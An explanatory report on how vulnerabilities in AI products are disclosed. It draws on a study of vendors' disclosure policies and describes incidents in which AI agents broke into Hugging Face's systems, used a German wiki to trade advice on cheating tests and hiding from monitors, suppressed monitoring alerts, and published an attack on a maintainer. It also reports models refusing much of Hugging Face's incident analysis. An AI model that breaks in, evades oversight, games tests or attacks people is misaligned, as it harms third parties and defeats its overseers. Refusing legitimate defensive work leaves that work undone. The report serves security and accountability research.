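AI companies have adopted this system only in part. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. Those that did mostly excluded jailbreaks and false answers, and more often than not they also excluded harmful replies, the kind of problem CCDH reported to OpenAI.

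### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher sends the vendor a private technical report. The vendor acknowledges it, checks that the flaw is real and develops a fix. The researcher publishes the details once users can install the fix, or when the disclosure deadline arrives.

Security researchers began setting deadlines because vendors were often slow to fix flaws without them. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, writes that its researchers let vendors choose the timetable for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, according to TechTarget. When it set its first deadline, of six months, vendors had yet to fix about 120 of the flaws it had reported, some of them three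 years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI staff later cut the limit to 120 days, and say this helped make vendors faster.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has the shortest normal deadline of the three. It announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not a fix was available (CERT/CC, 2000).

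| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Extension | Negotiable | 14 days, if a fix is about to appear | Rare |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Probably shorter | 7 days | 30 days for a critical flaw that a faulty fix left open |
| Vendor fixes it in time | Publication at about 45 days | Publication 30 days after the fix | Publication of an advisory |

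CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that 45 days is a tough target for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would probably not help. CERT/CC also argues against keeping unfixed flaws secret, because if nobody publishes them responsibly, frustrated researchers will publish them on their own to force the vendor to act.

Google Project Zero rarely publishes a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the 14-day extension. It published the other 60 (3%) without a fix, which could help attackers. Project Zero, judging its own policy, argues that attackers often find the same flaws themselves, and that anyone with the skills to turn one of its reports into a working attack could find another way in.

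A lone researcher might not get the same results. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of its success may have come from delaying other people's reports.

Under its *Disclosure Policy*, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) contacts an unresponsive vendor again after five business days, may use an intermediary after five more, and can publish 15 business days after the first contact. Jane Doe had no such leverage when OpenAI stopped answering her. Publishing her complaint would have exposed details of her own life, and she was asking OpenAI to act against one user, not to fix a product.

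In July 2025, Google Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of making it. According to Willis (2025), the announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but not the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, several reports that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Outsiders can therefore see when a vendor received a report, which they can't see for complaints to AI companies.

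### Contacts, bounties and safe harbour

A researcher first needs somewhere to send the report. A company can list its security contact and link to its disclosure policy in security.txt, a standard file on its website. A vulnerability disclosure programme adds rules about which products people may test and how. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports.

Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test and report in good faith. Without it, a researcher who probes a chatbot for leaks risks a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service or a computer misuse law. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a travel site that builds its chatbot on another firm's model can't make it on that firm's behalf.

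According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run bounties that cover AI, though Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open only to invited researchers. The Edinburgh researchers examined how common such practices are beyond the largest companies.

### How the researchers chose and read the policies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, started with product lists from the market research company Gartner in nine categories, including coding assistants, model providers and data science platforms. Merging duplicate entries gave them 264 companies. They excluded consultancies and firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. Gartner's customers use the lists to decide what to buy, so the sample covers mainstream products better than small ones.

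The study's researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found 168 policies and nothing for the other 96 companies, two of which may have closed. They may have missed a few contact addresses, but a security researcher in a hurry to report a problem would probably miss them too.

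They then sorted the text of the policies into 15 categories, such as safe harbour and response times. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they also split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme.

To check that the themes did not depend on one person's judgement, two of them coded the same 100 passages separately. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck, was 0.816. If *A* is the share of passages on which they agreed and *C* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance,

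kappa = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

A kappa of 0.816 indicates good agreement for this kind of work. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 20% of the passages, for instance, it would mean that the raters agreed on about 85%.

Archived copies of the vendors' policies show how they changed up to August 2025. The earliest mention of AI found in them dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. About 70% of the AI mentions date from 2023 and 2024.

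### What the vendors promise

Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% had a disclosure programme that paid nothing. Another 21 vendors (8%) gave only a contact address or similar channel. The remaining 36% had no reporting channel, although about a quarter of those published some information about their security.

Model providers did best: only 8% lacked a disclosure channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that these platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the gap less serious than it looks.

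Policies that mention AI are more complete than the others:

| What the policy contains | Mentions AI | Does not mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment on response times | 65% | 31% |
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| A list of what is in scope | 88% | 49% |
| A list of ineligible flaws | 79% | 41% |

A company with an experienced security team is more likely both to add a line about AI and to promise faster replies, so adding the line probably doesn't cause the promise.

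The percentages also leave out vendors with no policy. Applied to the 48 policies that mention AI and the 120 that don't, they imply that about 68 of the 264 vendors, roughly a quarter, made any commitment on response times. By the same calculation, only about a fifth offered safe harbour.

Piao and colleagues read the policies but did not send the vendors any reports, so their study can't show how long a company that promises an answer in five days actually takes. Some commitments, such as a promise to reply "as soon as possible", are too vague to break. Even a precise promise to reply may cover only an acknowledgement of the report.

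### What the vendors refuse to accept

Vendors welcome reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security failures. They are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
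| Prompt injection, or slipping instructions into what an AI system reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination, or false statements | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most policies don't mention AI, and many of those that do name only a few kinds of flaw.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding reports. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and four accepted the risk because it was low. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the flaw directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

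These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false, and a company that paid for each example would soon have thousands of claims that led to no patch. But the point about the user's own session is a poor reason to ignore the harm. People who asked Grok to undress women were using their own accounts, as was the man who allegedly had ChatGPT write psychological reports on Doe.

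Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database is more likely to include newsworthy events than leaks that companies quietly fix, so these problems may well make up a smaller share of all incidents. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these harms through a dedicated channel and let outside researchers study the data, even if bounties don't cover them.

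People also disagree about whether AI flaws need new rules. Some argue that existing policies already cover a leak of customers' data, whether it was caused by a bad database query or a manipulated chatbot. Others argue that a model's faults come from training, so a vendor may have no single line of code to correct. Both views seem right about different flaws. This fits the counts in the table, which show that vendors agree about data access but disagree about output.

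Disclosure deadlines are hard to apply to flaws that a vendor can't fix. When a vendor tells Google Project Zero that it won't fix something, the team publishes the details. Publishing the details of a powerful jailbreak could give everyone a method that works for months, but keeping them secret indefinitely would remove the pressure on the vendor to improve. A researcher could instead publish the date, the vendor, the product and the type of harm, but hold back the method. Google Project Zero now publishes the first three at the start of a case.

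### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles.

The 46 proactive vendors explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and give researchers examples or guidance. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

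The 115 silent vendors have a policy or contact that does not mention AI, but that doesn't always mean they refuse AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI vulnerabilities even though its policy doesn't discuss them. Another 49 of the silent vendors use a bounty platform whose form includes AI categories, so a researcher can submit a report without knowing whether the company wants it.

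Of the 103 restrictive vendors, only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI, and one of those, the Brazilian bank Nubank, calls its refusal temporary. The other 96 have no reporting channel, which at a young company may reflect carelessness rather than a decision to turn researchers away.

When a researcher can't reach a vendor, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests asking a coordinator to find a contact, or publishing without the vendor. It says vendors often become easier to reach after researchers have published without them once or twice. Piao and colleagues would prefer that every vendor publish an email address, which is easy to do, though someone has to read the messages.

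They also advise companies that build on someone else's model to forward relevant reports to its developer, or to name the model so that researchers can report to the developer themselves. Systems such as FLARE-AI would let one report reach several companies.

### Two disclosures with known dates

Researchers who find a flaw often publish a timeline with it, which can show how fast the company acted, something a policy can't show. In 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The browser company Brave reported one in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both flaws could have exposed users' private data.

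| Step | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Perplexity's Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Report | January 2025 | 25 July 2025 |
| Acknowledgement | Date not given | By 27 July |
| First attempt at a fix | April | 27 July |
| Completed fix | May | Brave confirms it on 13 August |
| Publication | 11 June | August |

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft took five months to deal with the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May, which would be about four months. The five-month figure seems to include the time until publication in June.

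Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft found further problems in May, after its first attempt at a fix. It says no customers were affected.

Aim chose to wait for a complete fix before publishing. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, it could have published by mid-March, before Microsoft had tried to fix the flaw. Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have passed in April or on 1 May. An earlier deadline might have made Microsoft act faster, but it might also have exposed customers while a new type of flaw was still unfixed. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, so the wait appears to have done no harm.

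Perplexity was much faster. According to Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet*, the company made an incomplete fix two days after Brave reported the vulnerability. On day 17, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish, and on day 19 it confirmed a working fix.

Brave, which reported the flaw, was also developing a similar assistant, according to Chaikin and Sahib in *Agentic Browser Security*. As a competitor, it had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, but Perplexity did not dispute the flaw. A Perplexity spokesperson said the two companies had worked together on the repair, according to PPC Land.

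The repair did not remove the underlying weakness. PPC Land reports that Brave found related flaws about two months later, and that on 22 October Perplexity's security team called this type of attack an unsolved problem. The "fix" date for an AI product can therefore be only the date the company blocked one version of an attack.

### Whether AI has changed the time to fix

AI systems now find vulnerabilities in other people's software on a large scale. *SoK*, a review published in November by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), compared the capabilities of these systems with public security records. CVE, the main public list of vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Entries that credit an AI system rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. They make up under 3% of the 2026 total, but most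 entries don't name the tool that found the flaw.

So far, this surge has not clearly slowed the vendors. In a sample of 1,417 ZDI cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to published fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median reached 148 days in the latest quarter, which would be the highest in the series and past ZDI's deadline, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

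The medians leave out flaws that vendors never fixed, and no case in the sample credits an AI system with finding the flaw. The figures therefore suggest that reports of AI-found flaws haven't greatly delayed vendors' responses to other reports, but they don't show how quickly vendors deal with the AI-found flaws.

The median time for Google's Chrome browser team to fix a flaw reported by an outsider fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 44 in 2025, and was between 36 and 45 in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may describe more urgent flaws or include better evidence, so the difference doesn't prove that Chrome gives AI-found flaws priority. Chrome also has paid staff and Google's money, which most software projects lack.

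### Why most reports sent in bulk remain unfixed

Many widely used programs depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who must check each report and write the fix. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of reports maintainers fixed varied widely, depending partly on how the reports reached them.

| Programme | How the reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | A small, selected number | 87 | 94% |
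| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing that predates AI-written reports | Through the maintainers' own tools | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux that also predates them | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

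Maintainers had fixed about 12% of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by early November 2026. The figures for recent programmes are low partly because some of the unfixed reports may have arrived only days before the count. But maintainers fixed about a quarter of syzbot's reports even after 90 days, so low fix rates predate AI-written reports. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in the software they test and the severity of what they find, so the way a report arrives can't explain the whole gap in fix rates.

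False reports used to be a large part of maintainers' workload. The maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports he received in 2025, and he announced the end of the project's bug bounty in January 2026. By October he said he was getting many good reports. The developers of the wolfSSL library confirmed 97% of the reports in one recent programme.

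Better reports save time but don't end the backlog. Suppose a maintainer works 40 hours a week on security and needs an hour to check each report and ten hours to fix each real flaw. If 5% of reports are real, each fix takes 20 hours of checking and ten of repair, so the maintainer can fix 1.3 flaws a week. If 97% are real, each fix takes about 11 hours, and the maintainer can fix 3.6. That is nearly three times as many, but if an AI system reports ten real flaws a week, the backlog still grows by more than six a week.

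Bounty platforms have begun to discourage careless reports, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) studies how barriers to reporting affect vendors' profits. Platforms could favour people with a good record, but this would shut out many useful newcomers. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits on CVE entries in 2026 went to people who had not been named in any earlier entry since 2018. Google and GitHub instead ask for proof that a flaw is real, which seems fairer, though nobody has measured whether it works.

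Lbath and colleagues advise that people who use AI should report only confirmed flaws and propose a fix for each. They present this as an untested deduction, but some evidence supports it. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches that one programme submitted. Three large vendors also shipped many times more fixes than before once they had scanned their own code, which they could repair without persuading anyone else.

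### Secrecy when several people find the same flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on a flaw staying secret while the vendor works on it. An older estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite is that someone else rediscovers about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. If *r* is that yearly share and *d* is the deadline in days, the chance of rediscovery before the deadline is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365)

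This gives a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days and 1.9% within ZDI's 120 days. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the 90-day figure would rise to about 13%. The tenfold increase is an assumption, but it illustrates why a deadline that was safe in 2016 may no longer be safe.

In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with an AI model as public from the start.

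Shorter deadlines would reduce this risk only if vendors could meet them. The ZDI medians suggest that many vendors already use most of the 120 days, and volunteers with a growing backlog would struggle to finish in 45. Attackers don't yet seem to have become faster overall. Among flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median gap between publication and listing has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022.

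## Hugging Face and OpenAI's agents: an incident whose source was unknown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or posting on websites.) Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly without knowing who was behind it or which company to contact. OpenAI did not establish that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

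The agents were part of an internal test, and no customer could use them. But they harmed another company, which then had to find out who was running them. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a free software project, had faced the same problem in February, when an agent with no known operator published an attack on his character.

### Who knew what in July

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Whose account |
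|---|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take their first recorded actions in the attack | Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | The agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | Both companies |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, having already told law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI writes to Hugging Face as a customer, asking about its own data | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems | OpenAI |
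| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days of that period.

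The dates from 17 July onwards follow the technical report that OpenAI published in August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, puts OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. Paganini (2026) relays a Reuters report that the companies did not speak about the attack until around 20 July. This is consistent with the earlier message if that message concerned only OpenAI's data.

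Reuters' sources also said OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI maintains that on 19 July it had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. It told Reuters that the agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

Hugging Face recognised in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but it could not tell which model powered the system. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards broken, or a freely downloadable one. The company wanted AI to help examine more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Anthropic's models refused much of this work because of their safety guardrails, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that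 it could run itself.

Law enforcement does not seem to have identified the source of the attack either. Reuters reported that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it, but the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. OpenAI's portal for police requests would have been little help to investigators who did not know OpenAI was involved.

### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI's message of 17 July was an early chance to identify where the agents came from. Hugging Face had just described an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI's incident responders had found on 5 July that agents in a test had taken control of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. Whoever wrote the message may not have known about the 5 July discovery, and OpenAI does not report that either company asked whether the agents might be OpenAI's.

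The companies discovered the source of the incident three days later, while cleaning up. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders examined files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service and found credentials for Hugging Face, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them.

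Hugging Face's investigation also found two other matching pieces of evidence, the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the server's name, or indicate whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had the name by 16 July, its records already contained the clue it needed.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to learn that this activity was the source of the attack.

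### How long each step took

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' first recorded action, 9 July | The companies make the connection, 20 July | 11 days |
| The agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | The companies make the connection, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | The companies make the connection, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's message as a customer, 17 July | The companies make the connection, 20 July | 3 days |
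| OpenAI's internal alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | OpenAI's public announcement, 21 July | 5 days |

Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation, close to the nine days in the table.

Hugging Face never sent OpenAI a report that its agents were attacking, so none of these intervals is exactly a response time. The public notice is the closest equivalent to a report, and OpenAI identified itself as the source four days after it. In September, OpenAI defended its response by saying it had disclosed the incident "the very next day", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is correct if the count starts on 20 July, but by then Hugging Face had spent a week investigating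 an unknown attacker.

The order of events was also unusual. Hugging Face had contained the damage to its own systems before OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI then began stopping the tests on 19 July because of a threat to itself, a day before it learned that it had harmed another company. It had kept running the same kind of test for the six days since the intrusion ended, so the agents could have attacked someone else.

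OpenAI was faster to notify the maker of the software whose flaw the agents had used earlier in the summer. It found signs of the problem on 5 July and reported the flaw the next day. It has a policy for such reports, with a dedicated mailing list and a preference for writing to the vendor's security address. It had no comparable procedure for asking whether its own agents were attacking another company.

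On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that during the incident the agents had also got into four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly, but did not name them or say when it had contacted them. In early September, it was still notifying people whom its models had affected less seriously.

### Criticism of OpenAI's response

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity that responders traced to a test of hacking ability, but the staff on call decided there was no need to stop it. After the 5 July discovery, OpenAI took the affected server offline and blocked the methods the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before the first recorded action in the Hugging Face attack.

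Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew what its agents were targeting. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response, and calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert that early would have helped Hugging Face more than any improvement in the companies' communication afterwards.

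On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, citing a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the attack for a week. In its technical report later that month, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may stop a test and who coordinates notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it did not set a time limit for notifying them.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's side of the incident comes from OpenAI. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and it invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. But it limited that review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal,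 told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate to give them access. Hugging Face can confirm what OpenAI told it and when, but not what OpenAI's staff knew earlier.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI made its announcement, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

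California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

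These accusations are mainly about preventing an attack, not about how soon OpenAI should have told Hugging Face. But one of them is also relevant to notification. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI began tracing the July attack because of an alert, so if agents can suppress the alert in a future attack, the company may not find out that it has a victim to warn.

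### Accounts with OpenAI's name on them

In another case, the agents left more obvious clues. For about two months from mid-May, AI agents exchanged messages on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone could edit. They made more than 15,000 edits, and about half their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June.

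A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, according to Reuters. They found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses, and concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down.

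OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. It said it had considered the episode similar to cases of unintended behaviour it had already described in its research publications. It did not say when it had learned about the agents. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, said in September that OpenAI had still not contacted him.

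The account names were useful evidence but not proof, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". A moderator who saw the names in June could reasonably have taken them for a joke or an attempt to blame OpenAI. The researchers needed the pattern of visits to make a stronger case, and even that was circumstantial until OpenAI confirmed it.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to it on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh rejected the change, which was clearly the work of AI, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had searched his earlier contributions for material, according to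 The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own machine, so Shambaugh could see the account and the software but had no company to complain to about the agent's behaviour.

Shambaugh searched publicly for the operator by writing about the attack on his blog and asking readers for tools to analyse the agent's activity. A reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to do it. In a later post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh reported that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published its attack eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that the agent was working without constant supervision, but it did not identify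 the operator or show whether that person had asked for the attack.

GitHub hosted the agent's account and, judging by the post's web address, the blog post. GitHub presumably had an email address for whoever opened the account, so it was better placed than Shambaugh to reach the operator. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it tried to contact the operator or took any other action. The Decoder found that the agent was still active on GitHub after the attack and that nobody had claimed responsibility.

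Shambaugh reported in a fourth post, listed in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that the operator had come forward anonymously. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment testing whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh's search therefore lasted at least six days and ended because the operator chose to come forward.

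Asking the AI companies might not have helped. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider that received Shambaugh's complaint might have found only fragments of the agent's work in its records.

### How an agent identifier would work

A Waymo car that blocks a fire engine has a licence plate and a code that firefighters can scan to reach the company, but agents on the internet have no equivalent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, so that people could find out whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

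A name alone is easy to fake, as the German case shows, so a useful identifier needs a digital signature. The operator holds a private key, which is a secret code, and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public one. A basic system could work as follows:

1. The operator registers a public key and an emergency contact.
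2. The agent's software signs each request that it sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature and records the identifier with the request.
4. If something goes wrong, the website's owner sends the identifier to the registry, which forwards a message to the operator.

A draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth covers much of the signing and checking. It lets a website verify which organisation's software is visiting, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will answer a complaint. For that, the contact record would need an address that staff monitor even at weekends; the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday. Giving each task its own identifier would also help a company running thousands of agents stop the right one.

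### What identifiers would have changed

A working contact at OpenAI could have shortened the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had reached OpenAI's security staff on 11 July, and they had begun stopping the tests as quickly as they did after their own alert, the agents might have had hours inside Hugging Face's systems instead of two and a half days. This assumes that OpenAI would have taken the call seriously, although its staff had let a suspicious test continue in June, and that Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack immediately. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its staff may have been slow to see the first signs.

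But the agents probably would not have carried an identifier. OpenAI did not intend them to reach the open internet, so it would have had little reason to register them. They also worked partly through other people's accounts and services. In those cases, a website would have seen the service's signature, if any, rather than OpenAI's.

A simpler arrangement might have worked better. Hugging Face could have sent the security teams of the large AI companies a list of the accounts and server names it had found, and asked each team to search its company's records. If OpenAI had received the list on 16 July, it could have started looking then for the outside account it found on 20 July. The companies would only need to agree on a list of contacts and promise to search. But a company might hesitate to send details of a break-in to competitors, and the attacker might be among the recipients.

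Shambaugh's case suits a registry better, since the agent was openly using its own account. A registry or GitHub could have forwarded his complaint to the operator on the first day without revealing who the operator was. That might not have achieved anything, because the operator may already have known about the blog post and left the agent running anyway. GitHub would still have needed a rule for such cases, such as suspending an agent's account if the operator doesn't answer within 24 hours.

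On the German wiki, a signature would have let the moderators tell OpenAI's agents from pranksters in June, giving them a reason to write to OpenAI more than two months before the researchers found the edits. But the agents had strong reasons not to sign anything, since they were exchanging advice on how to cheat in tests and hide their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI would therefore have had to add the signature at a point in its network that the agents could not control.

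### Privacy and evasion

A public registry of names would put some operators at risk, such as people who run agents to collect evidence of corruption or to post under a pseudonym in a country that jails critics. An angry stranger could also use it to find a hobbyist whose agent had made a harmless mistake. The registry could avoid most of these risks by forwarding messages to operators without revealing their addresses. It could keep names sealed unless a court ordered their release, but hackers and governments would want that list.

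Identifiers could also make people easy to track. If a woman's agent books a medical appointment, orders medicine and searches for a divorce lawyer under the same identifier, the companies could combine their records and learn a lot about her. Her agent could instead use a different identifier on each website, with only the registry able to connect them. But a website that had banned a harmful agent might then be unable to warn other websites about it.

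Evasion is harder to prevent. People can remove the code that signs requests if the software runs on their own computers. They can also register under a false name or steal someone else's key. A law that required identifiers would let prosecutors charge people for evading it, but someone would have to find them first.

Websites could respond by refusing agents that have no identifier. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many honest operators have adopted one. Let *m* be the share of agents that are malicious and *a* the share of honest agents that carry an identifier. If no malicious agent carries one, the share of unidentified agents that are malicious is

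*m*/(*m* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose 5% of agents are malicious. If half of the honest ones carry identifiers, only 9.5% of the unidentified agents are malicious, so a website that blocked them all would mostly turn away honest visitors. The malicious share rises to about 34% at 90% adoption and 84% at 99%. Early adopters would gain little, so operators may wait for others to adopt identifiers first.

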